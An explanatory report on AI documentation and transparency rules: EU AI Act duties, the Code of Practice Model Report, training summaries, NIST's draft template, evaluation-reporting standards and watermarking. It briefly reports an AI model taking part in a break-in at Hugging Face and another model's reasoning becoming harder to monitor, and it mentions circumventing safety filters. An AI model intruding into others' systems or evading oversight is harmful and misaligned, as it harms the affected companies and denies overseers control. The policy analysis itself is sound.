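Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other information to companies that build on their models. Providers of models with systemic risk must document much more. Those that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a Model Report when they launch such a model.

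### What every provider records

These duties begin at a hundredth of the training computation at which the law presumes systemic risk. The European Commission's factsheet *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* explains that a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train it.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the law as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus, which left this article unchanged. Besides the two kinds of documentation, the article requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content. The information for downstream providers must enable them to understand what the model can and cannot do and to comply with their own duties under the Act.

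Two annexes to the EU AI Act set the minimum contents of this documentation. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists what the authorities can request, including the model's design, training process, data, computation and energy use. *Annex XII* (European Commission), the shorter list for downstream providers, leaves out the training process and energy use but adds what a company needs to connect the model to its own software.

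The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* combines the two lists in a single *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories can fill in the form or record the same information another way. Ticks beside each field show who may receive that information.

| Group of fields | What downstream providers receive | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of the company and model, release dates, any older model it builds on | Proof that a copy of the model is authentic |
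| Model properties | Architecture, types and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, approximate model size | Design specifications and, for the AI Office, the exact model size |
| Distribution and licences | Ways to obtain the model, type of licence, extras such as training code | All distribution channels in the EU, and the licence itself |
| Use | Intended or forbidden uses, suitable products, hardware and software needed | Nothing more |
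| Training process | Nothing | Main steps, key design choices and the reasons for them |
| Data | Types of data, broad sources, cleaning methods | How the company chose the data, how much it used, and its checks for illegal content and bias |
| Computation | Nothing | Training time and number of operations |
| Energy | Nothing | Energy used in training, and computation needed to run the model |

The form's recommended lengths for written answers add up to about 3,000 words, including about 1,100 in fields for downstream providers. A small company could manage that if it took notes during training.

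The AI Office gets more precise figures than national authorities do. It might learn that a company used 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while a national authority would learn only that the number was around 10<sup>25</sup>. National authorities need the form mainly to check high-risk systems built on the model, such as the medical chatbot, which would rarely require the exact figure.

Downstream providers should receive their part of the documentation without having to ask, but authorities have to request theirs, and national authorities must do so through the AI Office. The requesting authority must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task. Everyone who receives the information has to keep it confidential.

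### Missing test results

The form has no field for test results or known limitations, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the model's evaluation results. A health firm could read every field meant for it and still not know how often the model gets doses wrong, or whether it does worse in Polish than in English.

The Code partly makes up for this. A downstream provider can ask for further information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, and a signatory has to answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The signatory can still protect trade secrets. But a firm is unlikely to ask about a weakness it has never heard of. A simple improvement would be to add fields for the main test results and known faults.

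A company that completes the form could therefore still fail to comply with the law. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Ten years of records, and the open-source exemption

Signatories update the documentation when the model changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market, so they have to keep a version from year eight for only two more years. Old versions matter because an accident may be discovered long after the company has replaced the model involved.

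Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare either kind of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must use a free and open licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public training summary.

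The usual argument for the exemption, that people can examine an open model themselves, is true only of the model's behaviour. They cannot tell from the weights how the developer chose the training data or what it did to remove illegal content. A health firm that builds on an exempt model has no right under Article 53 to the information in Annex XII. It would have to do more of its own testing or pick a developer that publishes documentation voluntarily.

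### The Model Report

For a model with systemic risk, a signatory also has to explain in a Model Report why it decided to proceed with the model. Commitment 7 in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out what the report must contain and when the AI Office must receive it.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and how the company intends it to behave |
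| 7.2 | The reasons why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and how the company made its decision |
| 7.3 | The results of the risk analysis and tests, the safeguards and security measures, and development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | Any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no outside evaluator |
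| 7.5 | Technical changes that could affect risks more widely, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read |
| 7.6 | Updates when the reasons no longer hold, and regular updates for the company's most capable models |
| 7.7 | Delivery to the AI Office, without redactions unless national security law requires them |

The conditions in Measure 7.2 may be the most useful part. In the biology test described earlier, the model scored 68% without its filters and 4% with them. If the company argues that the filters make the risk acceptable, it might add that this argument would fail if someone published a way around them. If someone later did, the company couldn't easily claim that it made no difference. But the company writes the conditions itself and could choose vague or unlikely ones.

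Including outside evaluators' reports does not mean that a company endorses them, so the AI Office can receive a critical report alongside the company's own favourable one. If outside evaluators took part, the company must also explain why it chose them.

### From notification to the next update

The following timeline is for an imagined company that has signed the Code and is planning a new model. It ignores public holidays.

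| Date | What the company does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Estimates that training will take 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the law presumes systemic risk |
| 15 January | Notifies the Commission | Without delay, and within two weeks |
| 12 February | Completes its safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before launch |
| 1 June | Launches the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the day of launch |
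| 24 June | Answers questions a health firm sent on 10 June | Within 14 days |
| 2 September | Finishes a new risk assessment and updates the report, because it wants to let the model run computer code | Before it releases a change that materially affects the model's risks |
| 6 September | Releases the change | Only after the update is complete |
| 9 September | Gives the AI Office the updated report | Within five business days of completing it |
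| 9 March 2028 | Sends the six-monthly update | At least every six months for its most capable models |
| 1 June 2037 | May discard the old documentation | Ten years after launch |

The AI Office receives the report when the model goes on sale, so it has no time to study it beforehand. The company does not need the office's approval. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, which would be 22 June in this example. In that case, it has to provide an interim report without delay, containing the reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in risk. The public could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office saw the full test results.

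The company could skip the March update if the model's abilities, tendencies and connections to other tools had not changed since the last report. It could also skip the update if a more capable model was due in less than a month, or if the model counted as similarly safe to an earlier one.

A model can become more dangerous even if it hasn't changed. If researchers published a way around the filters in October 2027, the company would have to update its report because its original reasons would no longer hold. For such discoveries, the Code requires only an update within a reasonable time. The AI Office could make the deadline more predictable by stating how many days it considers reasonable for events such as a newly published attack.

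### Records the company keeps

A Model Report leaves out much of the evidence behind it. Measure 10.1 therefore requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety measures and, as far as they know, how it fits into AI systems. They must keep these records for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request.

Signatories also keep track of the main decisions in their risk management and justify any unusual methods they rely on. They don't have to store this information in one place and can compile it on request. This saves work, but staff who compile a file two years after a launch may remember the reasons for a decision as clearer than they were. A company can avoid this by writing down its reasons when it makes the decision.

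### A company that retrains someone else's model

A company that modifies a model may become the provider of the new version and take on duties of its own. Under the Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original model's training.

If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with a legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the company becomes a provider if it uses more than one third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For other general-purpose models, the limit is about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

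These cases all start from a model with systemic risk that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train:

| Who changes the model | Operations used | Limit | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health firm that fine-tunes it on clinical text | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
| A laboratory that trains it further to reason better | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| A software company that knows the original figure | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | No |
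| The same company, if it cannot know or estimate the figure | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Yes |

In the last two rows, the company's duties depend on what it knows about the original model, but the Code's form does not give downstream providers the computation figure. The software company could ask for the figure as information it needs to comply with the Act, but it might have to argue with a supplier that considers it a trade secret.

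A new provider documents only its own modification. The Code's form has a field for naming the original model, and the new provider can add information about its own training data and computation to the existing documentation. If the original model has systemic risk, a company above the limit must also notify the Commission and manage the systemic risks of its version.

The rule spares small firms from documenting a model they did not build, and computation is easier to measure than danger. But computation is a poor guide to how much a modification matters. Someone could remove a model's refusals with far less computation than the health firm used, and would not become a provider under this test. Adding a powerful tool requires no training. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit at first, so for now the rule leaves most of the dangerous changes to the original developer's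 safeguards and to the law on finished systems. A better rule might add a second test for modifications that remove safeguards or take a model past a capability tier.

The limits may also change, since the European Commission notes in its factsheet that the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is under review. If the threshold rose to 10<sup>26</sup> and the guidelines kept the same fraction of it as the limit, a company that did not know how much computation was used to train the original model could use ten times as much computation before it became the provider of a model with systemic risk.

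### The first formal requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He writes that the AI Office expected companies to have checked whether the rules on general-purpose models and systemic risk applied to them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

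Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, and how they respond to outside safety recommendations. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training summary or had failed to answer informal requests.

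Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so the lack of a request doesn't show that a company had failed to comply or that it had satisfied the Commission. If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for failing to respond.

Formal requests are meant to supplement dialogue with providers. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first tool, and said that this would not change when enforcement began. Dialogue can fix a misunderstanding faster than an investigation can, but it leaves less for outsiders to examine. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, so a health firm that gets no answer within 14 days can now report it.

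Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how it complies with the AI Act in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). The document lists tests before release, system cards, outside red teams and two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework covers serious risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI's practices fit the Code and other laws. OpenAI also offers customers model documentation, usage policies and safety information to help them comply with the Act.

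The statement covers much of what the Code sets out, but it does not mention copyright or training data, which were among the main subjects of the Commission's requests a few weeks later. It also omits the intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed ten days earlier. Readers can learn from the statement which policies and documents OpenAI has, but they would need to know how the AI Office assessed the documents to judge whether they are good enough.

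### Can the AI Office compare the reports?

GovAI, a research organisation, argued in October 2026 that the Code leaves companies too much freedom in how they report biological risks. Two honest companies can make the same result look different. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory planning task with the help of each company's model, the first company might compare them with 100 people who had a search engine, 20 of whom succeeded, and report an improvement of 10 percentage points. The second might compare them with 100 people who had no outside help, five of whom succeeded, and report an improvement of 25 points. The AI Office might then conclude that the second model is much more dangerous.

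GovAI finds two other gaps. Evaluations focus on the ordinary public version of a model and less consistently cover versions for trusted customers, which may have weaker filters. The AI Office learns little about how companies monitor biological risks and respond to new findings, before and after release.

The organisation makes nine recommendations, and five areas have priority:

- evaluating the versions for trusted customers
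- setting up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release
- reporting how well safeguards withstand attempts at biological misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting how much a model helps people in a standard format

A company could reply that a fixed format would lock in today's tests. Researchers are still improving how they measure the help models give novices, and a company required to use an outdated test might spend less on a better one. The AI Office could meet this objection by requiring a small common set of results and letting companies add others. In the example, both companies would report the comparison with a search engine, and the second could also report its own comparison.

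Measure 7.1 of the Code already requires companies to describe how risks and safeguards differ between versions of a model, which should include versions for trusted customers. The AI Office can therefore ask for better descriptions without waiting for a new Code, although GovAI notes that some of its other recommendations need new guidance or a revised Code.

The AI Office could also get comparable results by running the same tests on every model itself. SecureBio (2026) says the office has chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations in a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI is also a member, so it has a professional interest in how the AI Office evaluates these risks. Companies would still need to run their own tests, since they know their models better and can test them earlier, but common tests could reveal when a company's report makes its model look unusually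 safe.

### Can it see the decisions behind them?

Martino Lena makes a different objection, that a report can describe every test accurately and still present a judgement as a technical fact. One of her examples comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success.

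The effect of such a choice can be large. Suppose a model completes 90 of 200 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails at 60. Its score depends on how the company counts the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| Leave out | 90 of 150 | 60% |
| Count as failures | 90 of 200 | 45% |

If the company had set its tier at 65%, the model would reach it only under the first rule. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it, but Martino Lena argues that the card does not describe the rule as a choice about which mistake to prefer.

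Her second example from the card is harder to settle with better tests. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably, but released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. Researchers can measure how much of the reasoning a monitor misses, but deciding how much should stop a release also depends on values. So does deciding when to stop testing, since another week might always find another fault.

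Martino Lena wants the next version of the Code to include her proposed taxonomy, which would list the points where such judgements arise. The AI Office could then compare companies' explanations over time and identify regular outliers.

The Code already covers part of this. Measure 7.2 requires companies to explain how they decided to go ahead, and Measure 10.1 requires them to record their main decisions. Martino Lena accepts that some parts of the Code require justifications. But companies still largely decide which choices are important enough to mention. The AI Office sees the records under Measure 10.1 only if it asks, and it is hard to ask for the reasons behind a decision that nobody outside the company knows about.

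A long list could also lead companies to routinely copy the same safe wording. The AI Office could start with a few decisions that can change the outcome, such as how companies count refusals, when they stop testing and who can overrule a risk team. It could then ask companies to report the result under each alternative, as in the table above. A company that had to report 70%, 60% and 45% together would struggle to present its preferred score as the only possible one.

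## Documentation for the public

The AI Office can ask a company for the records behind a test result, but the public has to rely on what the company publishes. The law leaves most of the detail in these publications to companies, though the EU's summary of training content has a fixed template. NIST and several groups of researchers have proposed common formats for other information.

### What companies must publish

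Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice requires a signatory to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

California's SB 53 goes further by requiring any developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish its safety framework. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that states the model's intended uses, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and explains how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five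 years.

The duty to explain redactions would be a useful addition to Measure 10.2, which also lets companies remove sensitive details from their summaries. Without an explanation, readers may not realise that anything is missing.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, but allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. A company that sells the same model in Europe, California and New York could save work by writing one framework that meets the strictest of the three rules.

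Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by the company's own models and loss of control over them. It also describes the tiers Anthropic uses to judge its models' abilities, how it protects their weights and how it responds to safety incidents. The framework describes what Anthropic has committed to check, and the results appear in its reports on particular models.

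### The EU's summary of training content

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's template requires more detail about some sources than others.

| Source of the data | What the company discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, and a general description of the others |
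| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
| Web pages the company collected | The names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
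| Users | Whether it trained on their prompts or other data, and which products the data came from |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it |

The company also describes how it respected requests not to use copyrighted material and how it removed illegal content. It gives the total amount of data only in very broad bands, which for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

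The rules on which sources to name leave large gaps. A company has to name only large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of their type that it used. If a company trained on 40 public text datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5%, and the company would not have to name any of them.

Small websites can also go unmentioned. A large company that collected pages from 2 million domains would list the 200,000 that supplied the most content, and a novelist's personal site would probably not be among them. A small company lists 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer, so it would list only 1,000 of the same 2 million. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted site.

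A company can avoid the domain list by taking its web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, instead of running its own crawler. The template treats the archive as a public dataset, so the company only has to name it and link to it.

Providers must publish the summary by the day they launch the model, on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. If they train the model further on new data, they update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models launched before 2 August 2025.

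### How many providers have published one

Companies were slow to start publishing summaries. The duty took effect in August 2025, but in December Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had not published any meaningful summaries for their new models. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, gives a count from 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began.

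By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries from 28 providers, as well as 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which AIAL had found none. Enforcement may explain much of the increase, but some of the newly listed summaries may simply have been hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

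One of the 46 models is GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has published a summary for a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna. AIAL notes that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol on Luna and the two do not differ significantly.

The group had graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness. Only 11 got a B+ or better for usefulness, while 27 got a D+ or lower, including all the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic. The highest marks went mostly to developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, but Bria AI, a commercial developer of image models, also got an A+ for usefulness.

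In August, AIAL reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so readers could not work out which pages were included. Some wording was too vague to check. For instance, Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a method to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did so for the model in question.

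The grades are the judgement of researchers who want fuller disclosure, and a low grade does not prove that a company broke the law. Low usefulness is partly due to the template, since a company can fill in every field correctly without helping most rightsholders. Companies that run their own crawlers failed more clearly by omitting their domain lists, which the AI Office could request without changing the template.

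### What NIST wants from a public document

The training summary covers only part of what people might want to know about a model. In the United States, NIST's draft AI 300-1, by Amironesei and Dunietz, offers a voluntary format for documenting the rest. It applies to any kind of AI model or dataset, including those that are not public, but not to whole AI systems.

The draft recommends eight qualities for a public document:

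- **Correctness**: the information is accurate and based on evidence.
- **Comprehensibility**: the intended readers can understand it.
- **Informativeness**: it has enough detail for readers to act on.
- **Judiciousness**: it leaves out private, secret and irrelevant material.
- **Freshness**: it describes the latest version.
- **Interoperability**: it follows the same conventions as other documents, with versions for both people and computers.
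- **Findability**: people can locate and open it easily.
- **Maintainability**: staff can update one part without rewriting the whole.

These qualities often conflict. A 100-page model card may be more informative than a two-page one, but it is harder to understand and to keep up to date. The draft suggests separate versions for different readers, or a layered format in which readers open the details they want. It lets the company decide the final balance based on its own objectives.

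Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend that staff write the documentation while they build the model, instead of at the end. Several experts should each describe their own work, and a "documentarian" should coordinate them. The developer should also ask readers what they need. In the medical example, the health firm could say it needs results for Polish as well as English.

### Filling in the model template

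The draft's template for models has eight main fields. NIST also provides a stricter default profile, which splits the fields into smaller ones and recommends or requires more of them. The last column shows what the developer in the medical example might write about its model, here called Alder-3.

| Field | Basic template | Default profile | Entry for Alder-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Alder-3, version 3.0, a text model released on 1 June 2027; documentation version 1.2 |
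| Intended use | Optional | Recommended | General writing and analysis; not for setting doses without a clinician's check |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders get access under specific terms | Paid access through an interface; no weapons work |
| Design | Optional | Recommended | Takes in text and produces text |
| Training | Optional | Recommended | Links to documents on three public datasets; a general description of the rest |
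| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended | 68% on 200 virology questions, compared with 60% for science undergraduates |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended | Monthly review of user reports; six months' notice before retirement |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Developed under version 2 of the company's safety framework |

Six of the dataset template's seven fields match those in the model template: identity, intended use, usage rights, evaluation, maintenance and governance. The seventh, composition and provenance, covers what the dataset contains and where it came from. The default profile requires companies to describe both and to state what personal data the dataset is known to contain.

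The two templates can be used together. If the developer of Alder-3 describes the model's training data, it should use the dataset template or link to a document that follows it. The developer could probably reuse much of its EU training summary for this description.

### The few binding rules

The draft uses "shall" sparingly. A company that claims to follow it must fill in the required fields and state whether it used the basic template or a particular profile. If the company publishes information that belongs in one of the template's fields, it must include or link to that information there, and keep unrelated material out. These rules have no legal force and only determine whether a claim to follow the draft is valid.

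Under the basic template, a company could follow every binding rule by publishing a page that only identifies the model. Readers could easily see that the page was incomplete, because seven of the template's eight fields would be missing, but the company could still claim conformity.

The default profile is stricter, but it surprisingly requires less for models than for datasets. A dataset's documentation must include a risk analysis if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to that dataset or a similar one. If the harm was traced to a model, the analysis is only recommended. A developer whose earlier model had broken into another company's computers could therefore leave out the risk analysis for a similar new model and still conform to the profile.

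Anyone can write a further profile for a particular industry, type of model or country. A profile can add fields or make optional ones compulsory, but cannot relax the basic template's requirements. A profile for medical use might require error rates for doses in every language the provider supports. Profiles are probably the best way to strengthen the standard, because a rule that suits a medical model would make little sense for one that sorts photographs of flowers.

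### Should the template cover whole systems?

The draft developed from an outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). In comments on the outline, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wanted documentation of whole systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business association, asked for a practical, scalable framework that fits companies' needs. It welcomed the outline's treatment of trade-offs and thought more standardisation could improve public documentation.

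NIST left systems out of the July draft. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that they found no principled reason to include some components, such as filters, and exclude others. Choosing is difficult because the health firm's chatbot also depends on its library of guidelines, its instructions and its chat window, each of which could change every week.

But leaving out the filters can mislead readers about the product they use. The entry for Alder-3 gives the score of 68% without filters but not the 4% with them, so readers can't tell from it that the chatbot may refuse a clinician's question. The draft allows extra fields, so the developer could add one for the filters, and a profile could make that field compulsory for chatbots.

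The Chamber has less reason to object to the July draft, since it requires so little. Many companies had also told NIST that a standard format would reduce the time and expertise needed to write and read documentation. This benefit depends on companies filling in the same fields. If one developer reports its evaluation results and another skips the field, the template does not help a customer compare their models. A profile for general-purpose models should at least require developers to report intended uses, known limitations and the main test results.

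According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), comments on the July draft were due by 16 September. NIST will use them to revise the draft, possibly for the last time, and then submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts it, committee members from other countries can change the text, including which fields are compulsory.

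### Reporting a dangerous-capability test

NIST's evaluation field has room for a test result but requires little about how the developer obtained it. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, fills this gap for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its questions fall into six groups:

1. What danger does the test relate to, and which result would be worrying or reassuring?
2. How did the developers write and grade the questions?
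3. Which version of the model did they test, with which safeguards and prompting methods?
4. What were the scores, and how uncertain are they?
5. How well do people do on the same test?
6. What did the company conclude, and what would have changed its mind?

The last group also includes questions about how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. The answers could reveal a rushed decision that the scores alone would not show.

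*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

Companies could improve their reports by copying each other. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, but no report met any of the other seven. No report included a sample question, full details of how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

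Missing details can change what a score seems to mean. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which they had to pick one answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have hidden a real improvement. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI could not have mentioned the difference.

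Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which showed that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. Gemini did better than the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts answered a harder version of one test.

Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. A test this small is also imprecise. If a model answered half the questions correctly, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way.

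These findings come from only three reports, all on models that companies have since replaced, and the three people who scored the reports had helped to write STREAM. The scorers tried to limit bias by recording their reasons and inviting the companies to dispute the scores. STREAM scores also measure only the reporting, so a company could score highly for an honest, complete account of a poor test.

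### How much detail is safe

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is more cautious than McCaslin and colleagues about publishing methods. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about biological tests into three tiers, though some items may move between tiers depending on the results.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public | Main findings, public benchmark results, how the researchers analysed the data, limitations of the study |
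| Trusted networks | Full descriptions of possible attacks, detailed test methods and results |
| Private | A model's specific weaknesses, private datasets |

The two proposals conflict over disclosing how evaluators got the model to perform at its best. Describing effective prompts could help an attacker, but without any description, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model is safe or the evaluators didn't try hard enough. Companies could publish the number of attempts, the amount of computing power used and the general types of technique, and have an independent body check the prompts, as McCaslin and colleagues propose for sensitive details.

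### Evaluation Cards

STREAM covers a few dangerous abilities, while most published scores concern ordinary ones such as mathematics and programming. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers such scores from many sources and shows the information readers need to interpret them. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate format for short summaries of evaluations.

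The tool first identifies what a score refers to. For example, someone may report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" when the figure is its accuracy on the advanced part of a particular 500-question version. The tool then shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether it matches other reports. It presents the same evidence differently to researchers and policy readers.

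Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same tests, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation fields filled in.

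Outside checks were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 52% of cases. These differences do not prove dishonesty, since the organisations may have used different prompts or settings, but so many settings are unreported that readers often cannot determine the cause.

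The figures may overstate how much companies leave out. The tool draws on databases and automatic extraction, so it could miss a setting that a company mentions only in the text of a long PDF. A document in the machine-readable form that NIST recommends would reduce such errors and let outsiders check thousands of results without asking each company to fill in another form.

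## Telling people that they face AI or AI output

Few patients will read a model card before asking a chatbot about a dose, so some transparency measures tell people at the moment of use that they are talking to an AI or looking at something an AI made. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue lists such measures, and EU law has required several of them since August 2026.

### Notices, labels, marks and detectors

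| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The chat window tells the patient that an AI is answering | People may stop noticing it |
| Visible label | The letters "AI" appear in the corner of a picture | Someone can crop it out |
| Signed metadata | The file carries a record of its origin, with a digital signature that reveals tampering | A screenshot leaves the record behind |
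| Watermark | The pixels, sound or choice of words contain a hidden pattern | Heavy editing weakens it, and reading it takes a matching tool |
| Detector for unmarked content | A program looks for statistical traces that AI tends to leave | It guesses, and can be wrong about people's own work |

Notices, labels, metadata and watermarks work only if someone adds them. Detectors can be used on unmarked content, but their errors can do harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays come from an AI, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the human essays. It would flag 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so a third of the accused students would be innocent.

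### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels in which to hide a pattern, so a text watermark changes how often a model chooses certain words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It works token by token:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and the rest. The division looks random to anyone without the key.
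3. The program slightly raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens, and the model picks one as usual.
4. The model repeats these steps for the next token, with a new division.

If the favoured half has a combined probability of 50% at some point in a sentence and the program multiplies the odds by 1.86, the probability rises to 65%. But if only one continuation makes sense and it is not a favoured one, the favoured half might start at 1% and rise only to about 2%. The watermark is therefore weak in text with few plausible continuations, such as a quotation.

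To test a text, someone with the key recreates the division at each position and counts the favoured tokens. Without a watermark, about half should be favoured by chance. In a text of 200 tokens, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07. If the count is 130, then

*z* = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

A count of 130 favoured tokens is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected number. Only about one in 75,000 unmarked texts would reach that count by chance. This is strong evidence of a watermark, but a service that used 130 as its threshold would still wrongly flag about 13 in every million human texts.

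### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act divides the duties between a system's provider and its deployer. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except for purely personal purposes.

| Duty | Who must do it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI | Provider | The fact is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing |
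| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data | Deployer | Some law enforcement |
| Label deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video that could pass as authentic | Deployer | Lighter rules for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Label AI text published to inform people on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person has reviewed the text, and someone holds editorial responsibility |

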